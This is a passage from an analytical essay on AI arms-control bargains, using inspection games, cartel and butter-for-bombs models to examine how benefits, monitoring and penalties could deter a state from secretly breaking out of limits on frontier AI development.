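A provider can shorten the delay by inspecting more often or choosing better inspection dates. Mathematicians study this choice in inspection games, in which an inspectorate with limited resources faces an operator who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes the inspectorate's aim, to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", from a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

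Suppose inspectors audit every declared data centre at the end of each year and can make one more visit during the year. If they always visit at the end of June, an operator that starts a forbidden run on 1 January or 1 July has six months before inspectors detect it. Choosing the date at random, with every day equally likely, does not help, because an operator that starts on 1 January still has six months on average.

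The inspector's best plan is to pick a random date in roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates in that period more likely, and never to visit after that. (With t in years, the probability density is 1/(1 − t) up to t = 1 − 1/e.) The operator can then expect no more than about 4.4 months before detection, whenever it starts. Avenhaus and Krieger devote a chapter to this game, known as Diamond's model, and its extensions.

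The improvement holds only if the operator must fix its starting date in advance. If it can wait for the inspectors to leave and start the next day, it can get six months again, and the inspectorate can do no better than the midyear visit. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a sequential game of this kind. Remote monitoring could restore surprise, since the operator would not see the inspectors looking.

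The operator may also count the inspections if their number is fixed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Dresher in which the inspectorate spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the operator breaks the rules at most once. After the last inspection, the operator can cheat without risk. Before then, the inspectorate can keep the operator honest if it can commit to a randomised plan. Without that commitment, an inspectorate that expected honesty would be tempted to skip the inspection, and the operator would know this. An agreement for AI restraint should therefore fund inspections indefinitely rather than set a total number.

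For declared sites, though, inspection dates make little difference to the benefit needed to secure restraint. A six-month delay raises the smallest sufficient benefit in the running example only from 7 to 7.3. Secret sites are the bigger problem. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors under the INF Treaty, START I and New START visit only the facilities that each side has declared, and each government looks for secret ones by other means, such as satellites. A recipient planning a breakout would presumably avoid declared sites, so the yearly chance of discovery would depend on satellite images, informants and records of chip sales. Extra visits to declared sites would hardly change it.

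### Discovery before the project is finished

So far, the recipient has kept the whole breakout gain even if the provider discovered the project in its first year. That assumption is too pessimistic if a breakout takes time and other states can stop it partway, for example by cutting off the supply of chips.

Suppose the provider again has a 25% chance of discovering the project at the end of each year, and that a project it discovers before completion brings the recipient nothing. If the project takes one year, the recipient's expected gain falls from 50 to 37.5, and the smallest benefit that deters it falls from 9.2 to 7.4. If the project takes four years, it has only a 32% chance of staying hidden to the end. The expected gain is then about 16, and a benefit of 4.3 is enough. (The recipient would also have wasted the money it spent on a failed project, which makes breakout a little less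 attractive still.)

The same rate of discovery deters much better when the project is slow and the provider can act on what it finds. Inspection theorists call the deadline for detection the critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines it as the longest an inspectorate can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives, and looks for inspection plans that deter violations under this deadline. In its model, the inspector makes a fixed number of visits and can raise false alarms, which harm both sides.

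Deterring the recipient and protecting other states are different goals. With the four-year project, a benefit of 5 a year would make breakout unprofitable on average, but a recipient that tried it anyway would succeed about one time in three. A provider that fears a successful breakout may want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

### Why Gan's agreement runs out of time

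Gan calculates a deadline of this kind for a pause in frontier AI. In the model, a leading power and a follower six months behind it have both stopped developing stronger systems, but either could secretly start again. If the follower did so while the leader remained paused, it would catch up in 12 months. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag because about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. The leader must discover the secret programme and restart its own within those 12 months.

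Each country has the same four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breach prefers racing to waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. The violator then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Evidence of a secret programme arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that cheats gives up a certain payoff of 2.5 for a gamble that yields 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, which requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, the two countries therefore need at least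 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate the first finding takes 31 months on average, so monitoring can deter a breakout even though it would usually fail to detect one within the window.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, the number of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At this maximum rate, the chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach 32%, a period Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up in less time, the monitoring needed to deter it lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

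At the start, a 12-month window is ample. But computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, keeps growing while the pause stops research. A follower that began cheating in the second year would start with the same capability and the same distance to cover as before, but with far more computing power.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
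|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its cost would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from racing. The gap between the two countries' best systems would still be exactly the same as on the first day. Gan offers this result as a test for agreements such as Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

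The reason the window shrinks is more convincing than the date it closes, because the date depends on the model's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The last workable date would be month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart after a finding or computing power doubled every three months. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

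The payoffs matter just as much, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of the values behind them. In the scenario that supplies the model's timings, an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the payoffs are based on only a 40% chance. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

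Catching up may also gain the follower little. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced systems first. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to coerce its rival.

The game covers a single review date, so the countries decide only once, and a breakout that isn't detected in time settles the outcome permanently. But in a benefits bargain, the provider can still stop supplying benefits years later. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because the countries would have more to lose. False findings could make it harder, and so could changes in computing investment made in response to the agreement.

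### Adding a payment to Gan's example

The pause in Gan's example is worth 1.5 to each country, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither country pays the other anything. To see what a benefit would do, suppose that the leader gives the follower 0.1, but only if both keep the pause. (This extension and its numbers are not in Gan's paper.)

The follower now gets 2.6 from cooperating, so a 27% chance of detection is enough to deter it, down from 32%. The leader gets only 2.4, so its gain over racing falls to 1.4 and it will pay for at most 0.0519 findings a month. The lower detection requirement outweighs the leader's reluctance to pay for monitoring, and the critical window falls from 6.89 to about 6.1 months. The agreement could then last until about month 22, roughly three months longer than without the payment.

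A payment of 0.3 is too much, because it would leave the leader a gain of only 1.2 from the pause and make cheating more tempting. Deterring the leader would take 0.0505 findings a month, even with the full 12-month window, and the leader would pay for only 0.0444. The bargain fails for the leader once the payment exceeds about 0.24, because the payment comes out of the gain that deters it from cheating.

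These results also assume that the follower loses the payment if it cheats. If it keeps the 0.1 whenever its breakout goes undetected, the critical window rises to 7.0 months, slightly worse than with no payment. The follower then receives the same payment whether it complies or cheats undetected, while the payment still reduces what the leader is willing to spend on monitoring. A provider would do better to delay the payment until it had checked the follower's compliance, if the follower would accept that.

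### Keeping the first defector's head start small

The speed of the response also matters in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which models two rival powers. The guarantees are devices built into AI chips that could let a state prove what its chips have been doing, or prevent the chips from doing forbidden work. The paper compares agreements based on these two functions with a short calculation.

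Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power and winning a race is worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability c if they race. If h is the first defector's chance of winning provided there is no catastrophe, neither power gains by defecting as long as

W(1 − c)h < 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement is stable if h, the first defector's chance of winning, is below 74%. In an even race h would be 50%, so the agreement can survive a considerable head start. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (W = 2), the limit falls to 56%, and even a small head start is enough to break it.

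The paper concludes that an agreement is usually safer with chips that only report what they are doing than with chips locked against training forbidden models. A power that had secretly found a way round the locks could race ahead while its rival was still working out how to remove them from its own chips. If the chips only report, the rival can restart as soon as it discovers the breach, which keeps h closer to 50%. Locks would be better if a state could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone had time to respond. They would also make a sudden collapse of the agreement less dangerous, since nobody could immediately turn all their chips to forbidden work.

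A benefit can raise the limit on the head start. If payments made the agreement worth 1.1 to a power instead of 1, that power would tolerate a head start h of up to 81% instead of 74%. The paper itself discusses concessions from the power that is behind to persuade the leader to sign.

The 74% limit is probably too generous, because in the model defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. The paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting. In the imagined bargain with a middle-sized country, unlike in either AI model, the provider has not promised to pause, so a recipient that starts years behind and breaks out in secret is unlikely to overtake it. Late discovery is therefore dangerous to the provider mainly if the recipient can do serious harm with a system well short of the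 frontier.

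## Can a state cheat in steps too small to be punished?

A recipient could violate the agreement in small ways, such as training a model slightly above the agreed limit, and gain part of what a full breakout would bring. A benefit that deters full breakout may not deter these smaller violations, because they are harder to notice and the provider may not want to end the whole bargain over one of them.

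### How large a violation pays?

Let x be the size of the violation, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for breakout. Suppose that a violation brings the recipient 50x, so half a breakout is worth 25. The provider discovers it with probability x² and then permanently stops the benefits, which costs the recipient 80, the provider's full leverage. The recipient's expected profit is

50x − 80x²

| Size of violation, x | Gain | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Expected profit |
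|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1% | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.31 | 15.6 | 10% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| 0.625 | 31.25 | 39% | 31.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 80 | −30 |

The threat deters full breakout, but a state would still gain more from any violation smaller than 0.625 than from complying, and it would gain most from one of about 0.31. Halving a violation halves the gain but cuts the chance of discovery to a quarter. A larger benefit would narrow the range of worthwhile violations, but no benefit could deter the smallest ones. With a benefit of 20 a year, leverage would be 180, and violations below 0.28 would still be worthwhile.

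This result depends on the risk of discovery shrinking faster than the gain as the violation gets smaller. If the chance of discovery were x instead of x², the expected profit would be 50x − 80x, which is negative at every size. Small violations would also be unprofitable if the gain were 50x², because partial progress would then be worth little. Nuclear weapons are closer to that case. Stafford and Trager point out that almost building one has little value, whereas they expect AI research to bring immediate benefits across the economy, from defence to grading homework. If so, cheating a little is more tempting with AI than the nuclear record would suggest.

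The loss of 80 also assumes that a recipient caught partway cannot complete the breakout, perhaps because the provider cuts off its chips along with the benefits. If it could still complete the breakout, it would lose less by being caught. Violations up to 0.74 would then benefit it, with the largest gain at about 0.41.

### How small steps add up

A recipient that gets away with one small violation can commit another. Suppose it takes one step a year and inspectors compare each year only with the year before. The chance of discovery then depends on the size of the latest step.

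| Number of equal steps | Chance of discovery at each step | Chance of completing the breakout unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 77% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 95% |

With ten steps, the recipient gains 5 each year at an expected loss of 0.8. The whole plan is worth about 26 today, allowing for the wait and the chance that discovery ends it early, whereas an immediate breakout would lose 30.

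The plan works much less well if inspectors measure the recipient's total progress against the original limit. The chance of discovery is 1% in the first year, 4% in the second, 9% in the third and 100% by the tenth. The recipient has a 54% chance of getting halfway unnoticed and about a 1% chance of getting nine tenths of the way. An agreement should therefore keep measuring against its original limit, even when the latest change looks minor.

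Lasting evidence helps deter even a single violation. In the first calculation, the provider had only one opportunity to discover it. If inspectors instead have the same probability x² of discovering it every year the bargain lasts, only violations below about 0.065 are profitable, and the most profitable one has an expected profit of 0.8 instead of 7.8.

Inspectors can rely on lasting evidence more for some kinds of progress than for others. A large data centre and its chips are still there next year. In the pause that Gan takes from Plan A, inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Algorithmic improvement, getting more capability from the same computing power, is harder to observe because it consists of ideas and code, needs no new building, and often resembles the research that an agreement would allow.

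Algorithmic improvement can also weaken a limit on computation even if nobody breaks it. If better methods made training 30% more efficient each year (an invented figure), the permitted computation would achieve more than twice as much training after three years. The parties would then have to decide whether the agreement limits computation or capability, and capability is harder to measure.

### Violations in plain view

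Small violations can succeed even when inspectors notice every one. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates this with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and each time his parents must decide whether so small a change is worth punishing. Soon he is swimming, and they ask only that he stay in sight.

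Cheating in small steps works because every commitment has some threshold below which nobody enforces it, and the threshold is usually unclear. A government can test it with a small trespass. If the other side objects, the government calls the trespass an accident and withdraws. If nobody objects, it continues and treats the trespass as a precedent. Schelling gives the example of a truce whose violations gradually grow, though no single violation is dramatic enough to bring the promised response.

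A single all-or-nothing penalty makes the provider's position worse. Suppose inspectors find a violation of size 0.1. If the provider permanently ends the benefits, the recipient has no further reason to hold back from the remaining nine tenths. The provider would be answering a small breach by inviting a large one. It will probably complain and keep paying, and the recipient knows this. If the provider then accepts the new position as normal, ten such steps amount to a breakout, with every step in full view. (A provider may shrink from punishing even a large breach if revocation is expensive.)

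Schelling called this "salami tactics", a term that Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s Rákosi claimed to have got his rivals to cut off larger and larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. Maass describes the tactic as a series of limited faits accomplis, in which a state takes something small and leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and risking a fight. Maass lists several conditions that make it attractive, including costly retaliation, a low chance of reversal, and a victim who can be persuaded not to fear further seizures. A benefits bargain could easily meet all three, particularly if the violation produces knowledge, which nobody can take back.

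The best evidence that states behave this way concerns territory. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 and found that states used this method far more often than coercive threats, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his later book argues that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued. The violation-size model predicts this pattern when a threat deters only large violations. But the count leaves out cases in which a government considered a seizure and decided against it, so it cannot show how often deterrence fails.

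In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman concludes that a threat that is credible against an all-out attack may not be credible against a fait accompli. He doubts that clearer warnings would solve the problem and often prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whose presence made it hard for their governments to ignore even a limited attack. He adds that placing a tripwire can itself be provocative.

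Some small violations may not be government policy. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that many attempts to seize small areas stem from career incentives within militaries, where the people involved want to be seen making them. An ambitious laboratory director could similarly exceed a limit on AI training without orders. The provider would struggle to tell this from a deliberate probe by the government, but it could ask the government to undo the violation and see whether it does.

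### Smaller penalties for smaller breaches

A provider can make its threat more believable by matching the penalty to the size of the breach. In the running example, the recipient gains 5 from a violation of 0.1 and loses 8 from a one-year suspension of benefits. If discovery is certain, the suspension is enough to deter the violation, and the provider can carry it out without giving up the recipient's future restraint.

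Schelling describes a case in which a supplier did something similar. In 1945, French forces occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew. But they depended completely on those supplies, and withdrawing fully reversed what they had done, whereas a recipient that deleted a forbidden model would keep the know-how.

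Schelling also suggests being unpredictable. If a country sometimes reacts strongly to a minor trespass, its rivals will be less inclined to look for loopholes. In the running example, a 1-in-16 chance of permanent cut-off is enough to deter a visible violation of 0.1, since the expected loss is 80/16, or 5. But if chance triggers the cut-off, the provider must still end a valuable bargain over something minor.

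Neither remedy does much to deter violations that the provider rarely discovers. To make a hidden violation unprofitable, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the chance of discovery, which is 50x/x², or 50/x. A violation of 0.1 would require a penalty of 500, several times the value of the whole bargain. The provider needs better detection to deter such violations, and a milder penalty would make them more attractive.

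### What does a strict trigger cost?

The provider could instead revoke the benefits at any sign of a violation, however slight. But slight signs also appear when the recipient has done nothing wrong, so a faulty sensor or an innocent rise in electricity use could end the agreement.

Suppose there is a false alarm in 5% of years, and each one permanently ends the benefits. A recipient that complies gets b this year. Next year, it has a 95% chance of still being in the bargain, worth V, and a 5% chance of being left with 2 a year, worth 20. So

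V = b + 0.9(0.95V + 0.05 × 20)

Breakout is still worth 70, and V reaches 70 only when b is 9.25. In general, if f is the yearly chance of a false alarm, the incentive constraint becomes

b ≥ v + (1 − δ)K + δfK

The final term is the extra loss from false alarms, 2.25 a year here. A benefit of 10 is still enough, but it would not be if the false-alarm rate rose above about 6.7%. Even at 5%, a recipient that never cheated would have only a 60% chance of keeping its benefits for ten years.

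Like other doubts about the bargain, false alarms raise the required benefit only if the cut-off also ends the recipient's chance to break out. If the recipient can still break out afterwards, 7 a year is still enough, but a faulty sensor could cause a breakout by triggering the cut-off.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price could fall because a firm cheated or because demand was weak.

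The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume restricting output. A firm that secretly produces more earns a little extra now but makes a return to competition more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of punishment, this risk just outweighs the extra profit, so nobody cheats.

Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm can work out that its rivals have complied, but the firms must punish one another anyway, because cheating would become safe if they excused every low price on the ground that nobody had cheated. Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s may have worked this way. Estimates for that industry roughly match an example in which a punishment occurs about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter acknowledge that the model's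 assumptions are restrictive, but it shows that an agreement can break down occasionally without failing.

A provider could copy the temporary punishment by suspending benefits after a warning sign. Suppose the sign appears in 5% of years when the recipient complies and in 50% of years when it commits a violation worth 5, and that inspectors can prevent further violations during a suspension. With a benefit of 10, a one-year suspension after each warning is too short to deter the violation, but two years is enough. With two-year suspensions, the bargain is worth about 94 to a recipient that complies, compared with 75 if every warning led to a permanent cut-off and 100 if there were no false alarms. The provider would reserve the permanent cut-off for a proven breakout.

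The evidence also becomes more reliable if the provider lets it accumulate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that might help partners cooperate: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of information. When partners see each other's actions perfectly, the three are equivalent. When they see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps, but faster decisions and faster reports can make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already low. Partners who get frequent reports have to react to little evidence at a time, so they punish each other by mistake more often.

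For example, the provider could review the warnings every three years and suspend benefits only if there were at least two. The chance that an innocent recipient faces a suspension over three years falls from 14% to 0.7%. A recipient that cheats every year still has a 50% chance of punishment, but one that cheats in a single year has only a 5% chance, so the rule works better against persistent violations than isolated ones. The recipient also must not know the count before the review. If it knew it had received no warnings in the first two years, it could cheat in the third without risking suspension.

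Whether this outweighs the case for fast detection depends on the violation. A provider should react quickly to clear evidence of a large breach, but it can wait when the evidence is weak and the possible breach is small.

Doubtful evidence also complicates the case for mild penalties. In a passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), David Pearce explains why the best cartel agreements in a related model respond only by carrying on as before or switching to the worst equilibrium. Punishing more often but less severely usually wastes value, because it means acting on weaker evidence, which is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. A suspension proportional to the breach therefore makes most sense when the breach is plain. A provider that responds to every ambiguous sign with a small fine may mostly be fining innocent behaviour.

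But a benefits bargain, unlike a cartel, can punish a suspected cheater without hurting everyone. In Green and Porter's model, the firms cannot single out a suspect, so a punishment hurts them all. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) proves that the folk theorem can hold even on noisy evidence, if the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The players can then transfer value from the likely cheater to the other side instead of destroying it. A provider that withholds a cash payment does this, since it keeps the money the recipient loses. But the provider then profits from false alarms as well as true ones, so the recipient would want somebody else to judge the evidence.

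### Should the bargain leave room for a little cheating?

Stafford and Trager suggest that some cheating could help. A state that is behind in AI might join an agreement it would otherwise refuse if it expected to get away with a little forbidden research. The leading state might tolerate this, because cheating on a grand scale would require hiring and purchases that it would probably notice. (They also study an agreement in which the leader cannot see the other side's research at all.)

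The running example supports part of this argument. Suppose the provider openly tolerates violations up to 0.1. The recipient gains 5 by violating up to that level, which leaves only 45 to gain from going further. The smallest benefit that deters larger violations is then 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 a year instead of 7, so the tolerance replaces part of the payment. It would also reduce false alarms, because inspectors could ignore readings just above the limit.

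The argument fails if the margin grows, since allowing another 0.1 each year would lead to a full breakout in ten years. The provider would do better to write the margin into the agreement, with a definite penalty for exceeding it, than to let the recipient discover it by testing. Even if the margin is fixed, its safety depends on the most dangerous thing a state can do within it. If a small algorithmic advance could make the permitted computing power much more capable, a tenth of the way to breakout may be too much to allow.

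## How much must the provider pay, and when is no deal possible?

The analysis so far has assumed that the provider offers whatever benefits deterrence requires. In practice it will do so only if restraint is worth more to it than what it gives up. The bargaining range is the set of benefits that are large enough to deter the recipient and small enough for the provider to accept. If the recipient's minimum is above the provider's maximum, no deal is possible.

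### The most a provider will pay

Let d be what the recipient's restraint is worth to the provider each year, and suppose that each unit of benefit costs the provider one unit. The provider can cheat too. If it withholds this year's payment, it still enjoys this year's restraint, worth d, but the recipient breaks out next year and the provider gets nothing more from the bargain. If it keeps paying, it gets d − b every year, which is worth (d − b)/(1 − δ). Paying is at least as good as withholding if

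b ≤ δd

If restraint is worth 12 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the provider will pay up to 10.8. The recipient needs at least 7, so any benefit between 7 and 10.8 can sustain the bargain. Slow detection raises the recipient's minimum. With a four-year delay it is 9.6, and with an eight-year delay it is 13.6, which is more than the provider will pay.

The range also depends on how efficiently the provider can deliver benefits. Giving the recipient access to a model on the provider's own machines might cost the provider half a unit for each unit the recipient gains, so it could offer a benefit of up to 21.6. But if the recipient could have bought most of the benefits anyway, delivering one unit might cost the provider two. It could then offer at most 5.4, which is less than the 7 the recipient needs, and the bargain would fail even though restraint is worth more than 7 to the provider.

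### Butter for bombs

The best-known model of such a purchase concerns nuclear weapons. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studies a "declining" state that wants to stop a "rising" one from building them. These are the provider and the recipient. They disagree over something they can divide, such as territory or influence, and each period they go through the same steps:

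1. The provider offers the recipient a share.
2. The recipient decides whether to build weapons, which is costly.
3. If it builds, the provider can attack before the weapons are ready.
4. If the provider doesn't attack, the recipient becomes stronger and can insist on a larger share from then on.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the whole prize is worth 1 per period. An unarmed recipient can insist on 0.3 and an armed one on 0.6. The weapons take one period to build, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

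| Outcome | When it happens | What the provider offers |
|---|---|---|
| The threat of force deters building | An attack costs the provider less than 2.7 | 0.3 |
| The cost of building deters it | Building costs the recipient more than 2.7 | 0.3 |
| The provider buys restraint | Building costs 1 and an attack costs more than 2.7 | About 0.49 |

The 2.7 in the second row is the present value of an extra 0.3 in every period after this one. The first row has the same figure because the provider loses what the recipient gains, assuming that an attack would preserve the provider's 0.7.

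In the third case, suppose the provider offers x each period. The recipient can accept it forever, which is worth x/(1 − δ). Or it can take x now, pay 1 to build, and get 0.6 from the next period. Restraint pays at least as well if

x/(1 − δ) ≥ x − 1 + 0.6δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to x ≥ 0.6 − (1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.49. This is the earlier incentive constraint for delayed detection, b ≥ v + (1 − δ)K/δ^L, with a post-breakout payoff of 0.6, a breakout gain of −1 and a delay of one period. The breakout gain is negative because building brings only expense at first.

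When K is negative, delay helps the provider. If the weapons took five periods to build and the recipient still paid the whole cost at the start, an offer of 0.43 would be enough, because the recipient would wait longer for its reward.

In the running example, breakout is profitable in itself. Here the profit comes from the provider, which has to give an armed recipient more than an unarmed one. Frontier AI could produce either kind of profit. A recipient could earn commercial profits from it without anyone's consent, and its military uses might also frighten other states into concessions.

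In Spaniel's bargain, the recipient complies because the slightly larger share it would get by building isn't worth the cost, so the provider doesn't need to threaten to end the payments. Spaniel explains that the provider keeps paying because the recipient would start building if the concessions stopped, and the two sides would lose the savings they had been sharing.

### Why cheap weapons can prevent a deal

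In this example, the provider will offer at most 0.57 for restraint. This is because it could instead offer only 0.3 and let the recipient build, keeping 0.7 now and 0.4 in every later period, worth 4.3 in total. The bargaining range runs from 0.49 to 0.57.

If building cost only 0.2, the recipient would need almost 0.58 and there would be no deal. The provider would have to start paying nearly the armed recipient's share one period before the weapons existed, and the small saving on construction wouldn't make up for that. In *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Phil Arena makes the general point that if weapons are too cheap, the recipient gains so much bargaining power that the provider loses interest in concessions. The recipient does best when weapons are cheap enough to make its threat to build them believable but expensive enough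 to make building them unattractive.

Making weapons more expensive can therefore benefit both sides. Raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.3 makes a deal possible at about 0.57. The recipient's total payoff rises from 5.5 to almost 5.7, and the provider's rises slightly too. CISAC's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the abstract of a talk by Spaniel at Stanford, draws the same conclusion about efforts to raise the cost of nuclear weapons. Controls on AI chips might also make a benefits deal easier to reach, provided they don't make breakout so expensive that the provider no longer needs to pay.

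In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme, and setting out to prove that power politics would doom such diplomacy. His model instead showed that deals could work, so he had to explain why any state builds nuclear weapons at all. His book's cases of nuclear diplomacy include Ukraine, Egypt, South Korea and Japan. But we can't tell from these cases how often concessions were decisive, and Arena, who finds the argument persuasive, doesn't claim that such deals are the main reason so few states have the bomb.

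A deal can fail because the provider's threat of force may grow. Suppose an attack isn't worthwhile for the provider this year but will be next year. From then on, the provider can deter building by threat alone, so it will offer only 0.3. A recipient that waits can expect 0.3 a period, worth 2.7 today, while one that builds now gets 5.4 minus the cost of 1. A generous offer this year doesn't help, because the recipient can accept it and build anyway. The provider would have to promise to keep making generous offers after it no longer needed to. Spaniel uses the changing credibility of preventive war to explain the origins of the Cold War. Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of several such commitment failures, and advances in AI could produce similar shifts.

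### Does a deal need the threat of war?

Spaniel assumes that the provider can see the recipient building weapons. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) includes a model, developed with Muhammet Bas, in which the provider sees a weapons programme only imperfectly. The programme has two stages, and the provider may learn that the recipient is investing without knowing how far it has got.

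In this model, a deal is possible only if there would be some risk of war without one, because building costs the recipient nothing and only war destroys value. Without that risk, a deal saves nothing that the two sides could share, and the provider would rather let the recipient arm than pay enough to stop it. In Spaniel's model, a deal also saves the cost of building, so it is possible even without a risk of war. The running example has a third source of savings, since breakout may hurt the provider more than it helps the recipient. A benefits bargain over AI therefore may not require a threat of war, but it does require that breakout would waste something.

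Once the provider knows that the programme is in its second stage, the model gives an exact condition for a deal. Let λ be the yearly chance that the programme succeeds, τ the yearly chance that the provider detects cheating, c the yearly cost of war to both sides together, and s the share of the prize that would move to the recipient if it armed. If the provider would go to war without a deal, the recipient can be induced to comply if

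[λ + τ(1 − λ)]c ≥ λs

The left side is the most the recipient could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating succeeds or the provider catches it. Success is included because it reveals the programme to the provider. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The next table assumes a success rate of 20% a year, a war that lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 a year, and a discount factor of 0.95. It also assumes that the provider expects to win 90% of the prize in a war fought before the recipient arms.

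| Share that would move to the recipient | Would the provider attack without a deal? | Yearly chance of detection needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | No deal possible |
| 0.15 | Yes | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 25% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 50% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 75% |

A weapon that changes little isn't worth fighting over, so the provider can't credibly threaten war to enforce a deal. As the weapon becomes more valuable, the threat becomes credible, but the temptation to cheat keeps growing. In this example, no amount of monitoring is enough above a share of 0.5. Better monitoring always helps. A less damaging war can make the threat credible, but it can also reduce what the two sides gain by avoiding war.

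### Why an early offer may be refused

A provider could try to buy restraint before a programme becomes dangerous. In a later version of the model, Bas and Coe find that a provider without a deal watches the programme and attacks only when it seems about to succeed. An early deal depends on the recipient's fear of that attack, but the provider may never become certain enough to attack some programmes.

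Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of completing its first stage each year and then a 10% chance of completing its second. After five years without news of its progress, the provider should put the chance that it has reached the second stage at 77%. If the second stage instead has a 50% chance of completion each year, that estimate never exceeds 43%, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have finished. Frontier AI may be closer to the second case if building a data centre takes years and the final training run takes months. That would weaken the threat behind an early deal.

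In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe predict that states will reach deals either when a weapons programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. The provider can enforce a late deal by threatening immediate conflict, but can enforce an early one only with sanctions. Even so, a late deal must be more generous. The gap probably arises because the programme has become too valuable for sanctions to deter it but isn't yet threatening enough to justify an attack.

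If the recipient expects a generous late deal, it will refuse the early one. Suppose it expects the provider to offer 12 a year after three more years of work on the forbidden capability. The work costs 2 a year, and the recipient gets no benefits in the meantime. Waiting is worth about 82 today, so the recipient will reject any early offer below 8.2 a year, even though 7 would have been enough to deter breakout if it expected no late deal.

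The provider might threaten never to make the late offer, but the threat is hard to believe because both sides will prefer a deal to war when the time comes. Coe suggests that a provider might carry it out to protect its reputation with other possible recipients. A coalition negotiating over AI with several countries would have the same reason to refuse a cheater a better deal, but it would then have to accept the danger of either attacking the cheater's programme or letting it run.

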